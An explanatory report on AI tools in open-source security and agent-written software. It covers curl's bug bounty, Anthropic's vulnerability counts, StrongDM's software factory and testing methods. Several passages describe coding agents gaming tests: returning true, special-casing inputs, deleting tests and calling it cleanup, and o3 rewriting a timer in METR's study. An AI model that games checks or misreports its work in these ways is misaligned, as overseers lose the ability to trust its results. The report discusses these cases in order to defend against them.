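curl has about 176,000 lines of C code and, by Stenberg's estimate, some thirty billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and servers. From April 2019 it paid a bounty for confirmed vulnerabilities through HackerOne, a platform for reporting them. By 2025 the payments were attracting people who submitted whatever a chatbot told them. LWN's account of a talk by Stenberg lists what he tried. He asked reporters to declare their use of AI, and after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned people, who could simply open new accounts. Public shaming worked a little better.

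The curl project received seven reports in one sixteen-hour period in January 2026, bringing the year's total to twenty. Some described real bugs, but none described a vulnerability, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project to* (2026). The bounty ended on 31 January, as Stenberg announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026).

AI was already helping curl by then. Scans with tools from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI led to 200 to 300 bug fixes over eight to ten months, and probably a dozen or more CVEs. AISLE, which sells one of the tools, claims credit for 24 pull requests and five CVEs from the months before the bug bounty closed.

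When curl returned to HackerOne in March, the invented reports had almost disappeared. Ending the payments may have driven away some careless reporters, but Stenberg mostly credits better tools. Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* quotes him as saying that countless other projects saw the same change. Around then, curl was confirming 15–16% of reports as vulnerabilities and another 30% as ordinary bugs, according to Elektroniktidningen's *Nödrop*. More than half were neither, and an expert still had to check each one.

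By late May more than one report a day was arriving, double the 2025 rate. Stenberg was spending almost all his time on the reports, and his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time. The maintainers responded by refusing vulnerability reports for all of July, though one person emailed one anyway. They rested and reviewed features that had been waiting. No emergency occurred, but Stenberg admits he can't yet know whether attackers gained anything from the pause.

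The reports resumed, and about ten arrived each day in one week of October, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026* (2026). Since 26 October, curl has handled flaws of low and medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess them and check the fixes. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the flaws. He sees no alternative, because the key maintainers are close to their limit.

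Stenberg now argues in *ignore the slop* (2026) that reports made with AI are typically accurate but much too long, and that a responsible project can't ignore them. His view of the companies' claims has changed less. In May, a scan with Claude Mythos listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl, but the team accepted only one, of low severity. Stenberg concluded that the excitement over the model was mostly marketing. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* reports that others in the industry thought the result reflected how well curl had already been checked. In September, Anthropic's new scanning service found one of curl's worst flaws in years, which made the program use memory it had already released. One scan of one well-maintained project was evidently too little evidence to judge such tools, favorably or unfavorably.

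### Firefox, Linux and the rest

Maintainers of 27 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, have told Stenberg that they see the same trend. According to Anthropic, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 after testing Mythos, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. This suggests that an organisation with paid developers who own the code can manage when flaws are found quickly. Stenberg's October slides also show the surge in the kernel, where three vulnerabilities that spring were prominent enough to be given names.

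Willy Tarreau, who maintains the load balancer HAProxy, has received reports of the same flaw on several consecutive days from people using similar tools. For flaws like these, he is giving up on embargoes, which are agreements to keep a flaw secret until it is fixed. When a widely available tool can find a flaw, someone else may soon find and publish it.

### Found, confirmed and patched

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested whether AI systems could both find and fix vulnerabilities in its AI Cyber Challenge. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams entered systems that worked without human help on open-source programs in which the organisers had planted flaws. Together the systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the programs, and supplied patches for 11. Planted flaws make scoring easy, but a system that can repair a known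 kind of mistake may do worse on a flaw that involves the program's design.

Google has separate agents for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. Big Sleep had reported 20 flaws by August 2025, and an expert checked each one before it was reported. CodeMender had placed 72 fixes in open-source projects by October 2025, after about six months, and Google's researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it. OpenAI's Aardvark, which became Codex Security in March 2026, found 92% of the known and planted flaws in OpenAI's own test repositories, but that figure doesn't show how many false alarms the agent raised. Outside those repositories, an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week on curl in cooperation with OpenAI, presumably using its models. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026* counted 22 issues from that week, of which the curl team had so far confirmed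 one as a vulnerability.

Anthropic publishes the fullest figures. In February 2026 it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 flaws in open-source code and that a person had validated each one, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). Anthropic's public count (2026) now reports each stage of the process separately.

| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
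|---|---|
| Claude suspected a flaw | 37,966 |
| An outside security firm reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firm judged it real | 6,009 |
| Maintainers received a report | 5,087 |
| Maintainers replied | 3,635 |
| A fix entered the project | 629 |

The rows aren't successive stages of a single process, because 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went straight to maintainers without an outside check. The table also has no row for patches that Claude wrote, and it counts a fix the same way whether the maintainer accepted Claude's patch, rewrote it or ignored it.

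The firms confirmed 94.2% of what they reviewed. In November, OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free service for open-source projects, sent the curl team 45 claimed vulnerabilities with no human review. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed only five, or 11%, though another 36 were ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong.

Most of the difference comes from what each group was judging. The firms' 94.2% includes duplicates and real bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, perhaps because no attacker can reach them. Counted in a similar way, 41 of curl's 45 reports, or 91%, described a real problem. The pattern was the same at wolfSSL, a cryptography library, where two of 74 reports were false but only five led to CVEs, according to *Anthropic выпустила ИИ-сканер уязвимостей для открытого кода* (2026). So Claude usually finds a real problem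 in the code but is often wrong that it matters for security. curl had also just tightened its criteria for a low-severity vulnerability, so its 11% is somewhat lower than it would have been under the old criteria.

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier was suspicious of Anthropic's earlier figures, objecting that almost none of the flaws had patches and that the company was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic partly addresses this with a public ledger containing a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report. Once the details of a finding are public, anyone can check them against the fingerprint. A match proves that Anthropic didn't change its description afterwards, but not that the flaw was real or serious. Outsiders still depend on the firms and the maintainers for that.

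### Why fixes fall behind

By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities and knew of 97 patches (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). Over the 23 weeks to 2 November, it added about 150 reports and 23 known patches a week. The share of reports with a known patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled to 4,458. If reporting stopped, patching those at 23 a week would take nearly four years.

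That estimate is too pessimistic in some respects. Anthropic misses some fixes that maintainers release without an advisory, some recent reports are still within the 90 days, and other reports describe bugs that nobody needs to fix urgently. The November totals exclude duplicates that Anthropic had previously counted, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026), so maintainers received more reports than the totals show. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down.

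Assessing a vulnerability report often takes more work than writing the patch. Stenberg estimates that assessment takes hours to days, and longer for the better reports, while the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the flaw. His slides quote an example from Contrast Security, a security software vendor. A scan of a 1.8-million-line company program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, checking them would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan. Most of that cost would remain even if an agent attached a patch to every finding.

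Better preparation can reduce the checking that maintainers have to do. Apache's threat models exclude findings that the project has already decided don't matter. Nesbitt (2026) is building Scrutineer for Alpha-Omega, a project that funds open-source security. The tool verifies each finding, works out whom to contact, drafts a fix and follows the case to publication. Both approaches shift checking from maintainers to whoever ran the scan. OSS Scanner instead leaves the checking to maintainers. Anthropic sends them the output unchecked because human validation had become a bottleneck, and offers the service only to teams that can keep up with verified serious reports.

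In three weeks, companies used Anthropic's commercial scanner to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own code, more than three times as many as the open-source programme has recorded in total. Anthropic attributes this to companies fixing their own software, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a disclosure process.

### Patches that remove only the symptom

Suppose an invitation with a very long event name crashes the calendar program, because the code copies the name into a space that is too small. An agent could make the import screen reject long names. The reproducer would then no longer crash the program and every test would pass, but a long name from a shared calendar would still reach the faulty copying code. A better patch corrects that code, and a thorough agent also checks for the same mistake in the handling of other fields.

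The right repair can be far from the failing line, as the serious flaw in curl shows. The program had kept a pointer, a record of where something sits in memory, after releasing that memory. Clearing this one pointer would stop the reported attack. Over the past few years, the team has also been replacing such pointers with identifiers that the program looks up each time, so that a similar mistake does less harm. An agent told to make a reproducer fail has no reason to propose this change, which affects the design of the whole library and makes curl a little slower.

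A fix can also upset people who relied on the old behaviour. In June curl began to ignore a stray dot after a numerical address, to fix a security problem the dot had caused. At least one user complained because he had expected an error. No test in curl would have caught this unless somebody had already written down that expectation.

Some of the patches proposed in the 45 November reports were almost exactly what curl needed, but more often a maintainer had to work through the long report and write the fix. The completely wrong report recommended replacing curl's correct method with one that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Rerunning the agent's own test would do little to catch such an error, since a test based on the same misunderstanding would fail on the correct code and pass on the dangerous version.

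Once a fix is published, both researchers and attackers can use models to look for what it missed. Stenberg says that whenever curl announces vulnerabilities, many researchers immediately have their models check the fixes for omissions and the nearby code for similar mistakes.

### Releasing a patch nobody has read

An agent's patch passes every test, and nobody has time to read it. Releasing it unread is better than waiting for a reader if

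s × r × w × L > q × M

Here s is the chance that the patch closes the hole, r is the weekly chance that someone exploits the hole, w is the number of weeks until a person could read the patch, and L is the loss from an attack. The chance that the patch does damage a reader would have prevented is q, and M is the loss from that damage.

Suppose a serious flaw has s = 0.8, r = 0.02 and L = $1,000,000, and its patch has q = 0.05 and M = $100,000. Releasing the patch unread costs $5,000. If nobody can read it for two weeks, waiting costs $32,000, so the project should release it unread. If someone can read it tomorrow, waiting costs only about $2,300, so reading it first is better. The two options cost the same when the wait is a little over two days. For a minor flaw with r = 0.0001 and L = $10,000, even a twenty-week wait costs just $16, so avoiding the wait justifies almost no risk from an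 unread patch.

These numbers are invented, but they suggest the dilemma is narrower than it looks. Serious flaws are rare enough that a person can read their fixes before release. The curl team could quickly rate over 90% of recent submissions below high severity, and it confirmed the serious report within hours of receiving it on 15 September. The team shortened its release cycle from eight weeks to six, deliberately avoided rushing further, and released the fix to users on 14 October. Releasing the fix without reading it would have saved very little of that month.

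The argument depends on ranking flaws correctly, which agents do poorly. It also treats each flaw separately, but an attacker may be able to combine several minor ones, so a project that leaves hundreds of them open can't assume that their combined risk is minor. Anthropic's early scans found flaws that together let an attacker run code on a machine without logging in.

A neglected project has a harder problem, because the wait for a patch may be years. It still needs someone with authority to release the patch, and that person could spend an hour reading it. If he can't judge the code, he may be able to turn off the feature that contains the flaw. Anthropic has started to recommend a broader version of this, according to TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues*. Its agents looked for code that strangers could reach unnecessarily. After Anthropic reported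 its findings to the developers of OpenSSH, a widely used program for remote access, they put about 20% of the code out of reach of anyone not logged in. This lowers the risk from flaws that nobody has found yet, and a maintainer can understand the change without understanding each flaw.

Anthropic leaves it to whoever receives its patches to decide whether to release them. It tells customers of *Claude Security* that nothing ships without their approval. In the terms for OSS Scanner, it warns that proposed patches may break code and limits its own liability to $1,000. A maintainer who releases a patch without reading it therefore takes on nearly all the risk.

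### How secure agents' own code is

Most of the flaws in these counts are in code that people wrote, often long ago, so the counts provide little evidence about the code agents write now. Kraishan found fewer security smells in agents' pull requests than in people's, which is encouraging, but the finding covers only what a scanner can recognise.

SusVibes, a benchmark from December 2025, gave a less encouraging result. It uses 200 feature requests from real projects in which human programmers had introduced a vulnerability while adding the feature. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4 wrote working code for 61% of the requests and secure code for only 10.5%. This shows that passing functional tests is poor evidence of security, and that agents introduce vulnerabilities in many of the same tasks where people did. It can't show that agents are worse than people, because the researchers chose tasks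 that people had got wrong. Much stronger models have appeared since, and their rate of secure code could be very different.

curl's records could eventually provide a better comparison, because the team works out which change introduced each confirmed flaw. If projects also recorded which changes agents wrote, they could compare the number of later vulnerabilities per thousand lines of agents' and people's code, matched by age and by part of the program. The matching is important, because new code has had less time for anyone to find its flaws, and agents may mostly receive the easier work. Contributors would have to disclose their use of agents honestly, which curl's reporters stopped doing after three or four reports.

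## Testing software that nobody reads

A team that doesn't read its code has to judge it by what the program does. Ordinary tests partly allow this, since a developer writes down an input and the expected result, and CI runs the program and compares. But the developer has usually read the code and has some idea of where it might go wrong. When agents write both the code and the tests, a full set of passing tests may show only that the code and the tests are consistent with each other.

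### StrongDM's factory

StrongDM sells software that controls who can reach a company's servers and data, yet its AI team's rules now forbid people to write or review code. Justin McCarthy, the chief technology officer, formed the team with Jay Taylor and Navan Chauhan on 14 July 2025, and in its first hour they adopted a charter of "hands off". In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) explains that earlier agents had piled up errors on long tasks until the program collapsed, but since late 2024 he had seen agents build on correct work.

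The agents made little progress until the team added tests, and then the agents began to take shortcuts. McCarthy's example is `return true`, a line that makes a function report success whatever the input. Suppose a function decides whether an employee may open a folder, and the only test uses an employee who may. `return true` passes that test but gives everyone access to every folder. More tests would have made this shortcut harder, but an agent that can edit the test files can rewrite a test to match bad code.

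StrongDM's team tests the whole program from outside using scenarios, which describe what a user does and what the user should get. The team often keeps scenarios outside the codebase so that the coding agents cannot fit the code to them. Willison, who saw the factory in October 2025, compares this to hiring an outside team of testers. According to StrongDM, people still define what the system should do, the scenarios it must handle and the constraints that matter.

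StrongDM's *The Principles* describes the resulting loop. The loop starts from a "seed", which can be a few sentences, a screenshot or an existing program. Agents write code, the factory runs the scenarios, and the agents get the results back. This repeats until the scenarios pass and keep passing.

### Satisfaction

Much of what StrongDM builds contains language models, so the same request can produce a different result each time. A single pass or fail is weak evidence of how well such a program works. The team therefore measures satisfaction, the share of observed runs across all scenarios that would probably satisfy the user. A language model judges each run. If the factory runs 40 scenarios 25 times each and the judge accepts 962 of the 1,000 runs, satisfaction is 96.2%.

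An average like this can hide a serious fault. If 39 of the 40 scenarios always succeed and one always fails, satisfaction is 97.5%, yet a feature is broken for everyone who uses it. User satisfaction is also an odd goal for security software, because an employee who is mistakenly given access to the payroll folder may be satisfied. Some scenarios have to test whether the software protects the employer, and a team should report those results separately, since one wrongly opened folder can matter more than a hundred slow replies.

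McCarthy publishes neither the team's scores nor the threshold for release. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) points out that even if he did, customers would have no standard for judging them. It suggests that a confident vendor could offer a warranty tied to satisfaction scores or scenario coverage, but it reports no known case of this, and insurers have no category for such software.

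### Copies of outside services

StrongDM's programs manage people's permissions in services that other companies run. Testing against the real services would be slow and sometimes dangerous, so the team had agents build working copies of Okta (which handles logins), Jira, Slack, Google Docs, Google Drive and Google Sheets, which it calls the Digital Twin Universe. The copies let the factory run thousands of scenarios an hour without hitting usage limits or paying for each request. The factory can also simulate failures that nobody could safely cause in the real services, and replay exactly the same conditions.

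Willison reports that the team gave an agent a service's public documentation and had it write a copy of the service as a single program, then add a simple user interface. Taylor's main method for making the copies accurate was to require them to work with the most popular public client libraries, the packages developers use to connect to the real service. StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe* adds that the team compares each copy with the live service until it stops finding differences.

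The client libraries and the live service are valuable because the team's own agents didn't write them. If an agent misread Okta's documentation, it could build the same mistake into both the product and the copy, and every scenario would pass. A client library written elsewhere would probably fail against that copy. But a comparison can find differences only in the behaviour it covers, and the real service can change the day after, so a team that relies on copies has to keep repeating the comparison.

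### The cost, and what became of the team

McCarthy's spending benchmark is at least $1,000 a day per engineer on tokens, the units of text that model companies charge for. For three engineers working 20 days a month, that comes to at least $60,000 a month. Willison finds the approach much less interesting at that price. A company would need products profitable enough to cover the cost, while competitors could copy its new features with a few hours of agent work. McCarthy doesn't report how many faults reached users, so outsiders can't judge what the spending achieved.

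The team released some of its code, including CXDB, a store for agents' conversation histories with about 32,000 lines in three languages. Anonymous readers in a Hacker News discussion, *Building Attractor*, noticed that CXDB's installation notes named a download that apparently did not exist, and one suspected several bugs after a few minutes of reading. These comments are weak evidence about the quality of the code. The bad instruction is easier to interpret, because a scenario in which a new user follows the installation notes would have exposed it.

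When McCarthy described the factory in February 2026, StrongDM was already being sold to Delinea, another company that sells access controls. Delinea had announced the purchase on 15 January and completed it on 5 March. Its announcement of the completion doesn't mention the factory (Delinea, 2026). The main product continues under Delinea, and Delinea's *StrongDM* says nothing changes for existing customers.

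All three founders of the AI team have left. Commoncog's *Reflections on the Software Dark Factory Q&A* reports that Taylor and Chauhan had started their own company by June. Its author had doubted that anyone could produce good software quickly and at scale without a person reading the code. A speaker biography on the conference site Sched lists McCarthy as the head of Diffusion, which builds software factories for "high-consequence settings". People often leave after a takeover, so the departures don't show that the factory failed.

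At least one of the AI team's products survived the takeover. StrongDM's *Factory* lists StrongDM ID, an identity system, among the tools the team built. Two weeks after the takeover, Yubico (2026) announced that it and Delinea would combine StrongDM ID with Yubico's hardware security keys. In the combined system, a person has to approve a release with a physical key before a software factory can ship the code. This proves that a particular person was present and approved the release, though that person may not have read any of the code.

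### How agents pass tests without solving the problem

The crudest way for an agent to game a test is to write `return true`. It can also write a special case for the exact input the test uses, loosen the expected result, or delete the test and report the deletion as cleanup. Agents usually do this because their instructions, and often their training, reward passing tests, and a shortcut sometimes passes more easily than a real solution.

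How often agents game their scoring depends heavily on the task. In June 2025, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that OpenAI's o3 gamed the scoring in 0.7% of runs on a broad set of mostly software tasks, but in 30.4% of runs on a set of AI research tasks. In one case, o3 was asked to make a program faster and rewrote the timer instead. METR suggests that the rate was so much higher on the research tasks partly because the agent could see the scoring code.

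*ImpossibleBench*, published by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini in October 2025, altered the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, so an agent could pass only by breaking the instructions. GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on one version, built from SWE-bench. The benchmark measures what an agent does when no honest solution exists, and most maintenance tasks do have one. But real projects contain wrong tests too, and a developer would want the agent to report them. Both studies used models from 2025, and current agents may behave differently.

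In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests reduced gaming to nearly zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks because they lost useful feedback. When agents could read the tests but not edit them, they kept most of the benefit of that feedback, but they could still write special cases. Gaming also fell sharply for some models when they could stop and ask for human help.

A project can protect its test files by having CI restore the approved versions before each run and by requiring a person to approve any change to them. New features often need different tests, so someone still has to review those changes. In the projects Agarwal and colleagues studied, agents' changes to tests were the ones people most often left unreviewed.

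Another defence is to have one agent write tests from the specification without seeing the code, while a second agent writes the code and can't edit the tests. This prevents the tests from being written to match whatever the code does. It doesn't help if the specification is ambiguous and both agents misread it in the same way.

Hidden tests also become less hidden with use. If each failure report gives the exact input and the expected answer, a coding agent can collect them and write code that handles only those cases. A safer report would say, for example, that a departing employee kept access to a folder, without naming the employee or the folder. Storing the tests in another repository does not hide them if the agent has a password that opens it.

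### What 300 clean runs prove

Suppose a program succeeds in 300 independent runs. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. The 3/n limit for clean readings of code changes comes from the same calculation. The chance of n clean runs with a failure rate of p is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this to 5% gives

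p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

At 3,000 runs an hour, one hour without a failure supports a failure rate below 0.1%. At that rate, a program that handles a million requests a day could fail 1,000 times a day. Supporting a rate below one in a million would take three million runs without a failure, or about six weeks of testing, and strictly speaking the team would have to start again each time the code changed.

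The runs also have to be independent. If the team runs 30 scenarios ten times each and the program always responds to the same input in the same way, the repeats add no information, so the effective n is 30 and the limit is 10%. If the program contains a language model, repeats show how consistently it handles those 30 scenarios, but not how it would handle others.

A factory that keeps trying until it succeeds creates another problem. Suppose an agent writes 20 versions, each with a true failure rate of 1%, and tests each one on 300 fresh runs. The chance that at least one version gets through cleanly is

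1 − (1 − 0.049)²⁰ ≈ 63%

so the winning version may owe its record to luck. StrongDM compares its scenarios to a holdout set, the data that machine learning researchers keep back to test a finished model. But its loop runs until those scenarios pass, which uses them up as an independent test. A team that wants to rely on the 3/n limit should keep some scenarios out of the loop entirely, use them once before a release, and then replace them.

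Even a properly independent test covers only situations like those it samples. If the calendar program's tests choose appointments at random from the 8,760 hours of a year, 300 runs have only a 3.4% chance of including the hour that repeats when the clocks go back in autumn. The program could show every appointment in that hour incorrectly and still pass almost every time. A developer who thinks of the clock change can add a scenario for it, but no developer thinks of every such case.

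A program's average performance is almost irrelevant against attackers, because they choose their inputs. A login program that accepts one particular 12-character string as anybody's password would handle billions of random logins correctly, but an attacker who discovers the string will use it every time. StrongDM lists "adversarial use" among the things a factory can learn from, which helps with attacks that its agents or engineers think of.

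Testing sets no upper limit on the failure rate for needs that nobody wrote down. If no scenario includes a blind person using a screen reader, the number of test runs (n) for that group is zero, even after a million clean runs with other users.

### When a model grades another model's work

Satisfaction depends on a model judge recognising bad results. If the judge catches only a share c of failures, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 3/n to 3/(c × n). With c = 0.5, 300 runs that the judge accepts support only the claim that the failure rate is under 2%.

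Stanford Law School's main objection is that c may be lowest where it matters most, because a judge similar to the coding model may share its blind spots. Suppose the specification says to remove employees' access when they leave. The company means as soon as a manager dismisses them, but the coding model may take it to mean the end of their last working day. If the judge reads it the same way, it will approve every run, so c is zero for this fault and more testing doesn't help.

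The objection is right about requirements but weaker for results that a program can check. Someone at the company could write a scenario in which a manager dismisses Alice at 14:00 and Alice tries to open the payroll folder at 14:01. A few lines of ordinary code can check whether it opened. The team then needs a model only for questions that code can't answer, such as whether a summary is clear. At StrongDM, people define the scenarios, so some human assumptions enter the process, though McCarthy doesn't say how much of each scenario a person writes.

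A team can also estimate c by planting failures and counting how many the judge catches, and by having people grade a random sample of the runs it accepted. This takes far less work than reading the code, and a customer-support worker could do it. But planted failures resemble mistakes the team already knows about, so the estimate will probably be too high. A judge from another company may make different mistakes. However, mixing vendors gave little benefit in Yang and colleagues' code review test, and nobody has published a similar test for scenarios.

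### Other substitutes for reading

*Agentic Code Quality* (Osmani, 2026) describes an alternative to reading every change: a set of automatic gates, each meant to catch a different kind of fault. Osmani also discusses a list by Guillermo Rauch, Vercel's chief executive, of situations where it may be acceptable to skip reading the changes, and notes that the stakes are low in all of them, as with a prototype or a program with no users.

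Property-based testing replaces individual examples with a rule that should hold for every input. A tool generates hundreds of inputs and looks for one that breaks the rule. For the calendar, the rule might be that converting a time to UTC and back returns the original time. This could expose errors in handling the repeated hour in autumn, provided the tool tries dates near the clock change. But a function that returns every time unconverted would also satisfy the rule, so the calendar's tests still need a few examples with known answers.

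Fuzzers can test a program with no rule beyond "don't crash". Many of them keep any input that reaches new code and vary it further, which lets them test code that random input would rarely reach. A crash proves that a fault exists, but a week without crashes is much weaker evidence that there are none. Checking only for crashes also misses faults that don't cause one, such as an appointment shown an hour late.

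When an older program already does the job, a team can give both versions the same inputs and compare the results. Bun's existing test suite served a similar purpose in its move to Rust. A comparison can cover millions of cases without anyone working out the correct outputs, but it can't test a new feature, and it treats the old program's bugs as correct. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and others at the University of Utah used a similar comparison to test compilers. They generated random programs, compiled each with several compilers and compared how the compiled programs behaved. They found more than 325 previously unknown bugs.

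Mutation testing checks whether tests detect changes in the code. A tool makes small changes, such as turning "before" into "before or at", and reruns the tests after each one. If the tests fail on 92 of 100 altered versions, the other eight contain changes to behaviour that no test checks, or changes that make no difference. This is a good way to expose the empty tests that agents sometimes write. It can't reveal a missing feature, because there is no code to alter, or a test that expects the wrong result, because such a test can catch alterations as reliably as a correct one.

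Static analysis examines code without running it. A type checker can rule out some mistakes on every path through the program, such as adding a date to a name, and a scanner can find a password written into the code. Neither can check whether the program has the right time for a dentist's appointment.

Formal proof comes closest to removing the problem of rare inputs. A developer or agent states exactly what the code must do and writes a proof that it does so for every possible input. A small, well-tested program then checks the proof. The Utah researchers also tested CompCert, a C compiler whose core has such a proof. They found bugs in parts the proof did not cover, but after six years of processor time they had found none of the kind that they found in the core of every other compiler they tested. A proof holds only for what its statement covers, and an agent could make the statement easier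 to prove by adding an assumption without mentioning it. Somebody therefore has to read the statement, which is usually much shorter than the code.

These gates take time and computing power, and agents can produce changes faster than the gates can check them. Osmani sees three options: add checking capacity, slow the agents down, or accept lower quality. A team that doesn't choose deliberately is likely to end up with lower quality, because a growing queue makes people want to switch off the slowest check.

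Gradual release tests the program on real users, who have rare inputs and unwritten needs that the scenarios don't cover. The team gives a new version to perhaps 1% of users, watches for errors and complaints, and then either expands the release or withdraws it. If the program has 200,000 users, the trial includes 2,000 of them, and a fault that affects one user in 10,000 has an 82% chance of affecting nobody in the trial. A fault in handling the autumn clock change will not appear in a June trial. If a routine wrongly deletes appointments, the trial can reveal the fault only after at least one user has lost some.

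## Keeping an agent-written codebase orderly

A program can pass every test and still become harder to change. The calendar program might convert times correctly in six places, each with its own code, so that a new rule about time zones takes six edits instead of one. Behavioural tests can't detect this, because the times are correct either way. People who read the code sometimes notice the repetition and remove it, so a team that leaves the code to agents needs some other way to find it.

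### Why order decays

Agents copy the patterns they find in a codebase. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex repeated the patterns already in the repository, including the poor ones. Suppose 2 of a program's 20 time conversions bypass the shared function, and each new conversion copies an existing one at random. The expected share of bad conversions stays at 10%, so about 20 will be bad once the program has 200. Removing them takes ten times as much work as removing the first two, and any new mistakes add to the total.

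Agents also write new helper functions when suitable ones already exist. Farrag cites a study of the Python project crewAI in which agents often ignored chances to reuse existing code. An agent finds code mainly by searching, and a search for "convert time" may miss a function called `normalise_event`.

Some of the information an agent needs is not in the repository. If a team agreed in a chat channel that only one module may write to the database, an agent has no way to find out. A new employee could ask, and would remember the answer. Farrag's data suggest that this gap grows with a project's size. For every tenfold increase in the number of code files, the odds that a reviewer's comment on an agent's pull request names existing code outside the change rise by 35%. That would raise the average rate of 6.5% to about 8.6%. People's pull requests show a similar pattern, so the data don't establish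 that agents need more of these reminders than people do.

### OpenAI's product with no hand-written code

In late August 2025 a team at OpenAI started a new product with the rule that no person would write any of its code. Codex wrote the application, the tests, the CI configuration, the documentation and the team's internal tools. Five months later the repository had about a million lines, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Three engineers directed the work at first, and the team later grew to seven. Hundreds of OpenAI employees and some outside testers used the product. Lopopolo estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long, but the team had no comparison project, and OpenAI sells Codex.

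An engineer describes a task, and Codex revises its work until the review agents have no more objections. People may review a pull request but don't have to. Latent Space, which interviewed Lopopolo, reported that by April 2026 nobody was reviewing code before the merge.

The team averaged 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day. A million lines over 1,500 pull requests is about 670 lines each, not counting lines that later changes replaced. At 500 lines an hour, an engineer would need 4.7 hours a day to read 3.5 pull requests.

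### Maps, layers and clean-up agents

The team first put all its guidance in one large instruction file, which the agent received with every task. The file left less room in the agent's context for the task, went out of date, and was hard to check automatically. The team replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points the agent to a folder of design documents, product specifications and plans. For complex work, the agent keeps a plan in the repository with a log of its progress and decisions, so a later agent can look up why the code is written the way it is. CI checks that the documents are current and link to one another correctly. A separate agent looks for documents that no longer match the code and opens pull requests to correct them.

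The team uses programs to enforce the rules it cares most about, because agents don't always follow documentation. Each part of the product has the same fixed layers, from basic data types up to the user interface, and code may depend on lower layers but not higher ones. In a calendar program built this way, the code for a screen could request appointments from the storage code, but the storage code could not open a screen. Shared services such as login connect through a single interface. A custom check rejects any change that breaks these rules.

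The error messages from these checks include instructions for fixing the problem. For example, a report of an illegal import might come with an instruction to move the shared definition to the types layer. The agent gets the instruction when it needs it, and the rule takes up no space in its context during other tasks. This is probably the easiest of the team's methods for other projects to copy. However, a program can check only what somebody can define precisely. A check might confirm that two functions are in the correct layer but miss that they calculate the same date in different ways.

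The engineers used to spend every Friday cleaning up poor code written by the agents. The work grew faster than they could do it, so they stopped and wrote down a set of rules, such as using shared helpers and never guessing the format of incoming data. Background agents now regularly scan the code for violations, update a document that grades each part of the product, and open small pull requests with repairs. Lopopolo says a person could review most of these in under a minute, and that the system can merge them automatically.

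He doesn't say whether the code improved after the agents took over the Friday work. The grades are weak evidence because the same kind of agent wrote the code and maintains the grades. A count of duplicated functions or of faults per month would be stronger evidence.

Lopopolo also warns that the methods depend heavily on this repository's structure and tools, and shouldn't be assumed to work elsewhere without a similar investment. The team doesn't know whether the design will stay coherent over years. The product started with no old code, and most of its users worked for the same company. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a memo from the consultancy Thoughtworks, argues in a later note that such systems of guides and checks "can only go so far", and should direct human effort to where it matters most.

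### What instruction files achieve

Independent tests of instruction files have found little benefit. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents, with models including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on 300 tasks from well-known Python projects and 138 from smaller projects whose developers had written such files. Model-generated files did not significantly change the share of tasks solved, and they raised costs by 20% to 23%. The developers' own files raised success by 2.4%, which could easily be chance. A smaller experiment on three Python repositories, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), also detected no gain in correctness, though one way of supplying the files reduced needless runs of the full test suite.

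These experiments scored agents on whether the tests passed, while OpenAI's team uses its documents mainly to keep the code consistent. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents do follow the instructions in these files, which is useful for rules about naming or the choice of a library. General overviews of the repository didn't help, and they advise including only requirements that an agent can't find elsewhere. OpenAI's map is partly an overview, so a team copying it should test whether agents solve more tasks with it than without it.

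### KubeStellar and measured autonomy

KubeStellar Console is an open-source dashboard for managing groups of servers. Its only maintainer started it in mid-December 2025 with two coding agents working in parallel. He describes the project on the website of the CNCF, the foundation that hosts it. For two weeks the agents finished three-day jobs in hours. Then they began to overwrite the previous day's design decisions and edit files he hadn't mentioned, and each repair broke something else. He ended up spending more time reverting changes than reviewing them, and decided to scrap the approach.

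He began his new approach by writing a guide to his reasons for rejecting pull requests. It covered about 90% of them, and the mistakes stopped recurring. The guide fits the advice from Gloaguen and colleagues, because every entry is a requirement that an agent had failed to infer from the code. He then spent four weeks adding tests, and recorded how many pull requests he accepted in each category of work. He let the system choose more of its own tasks only after taking these steps.

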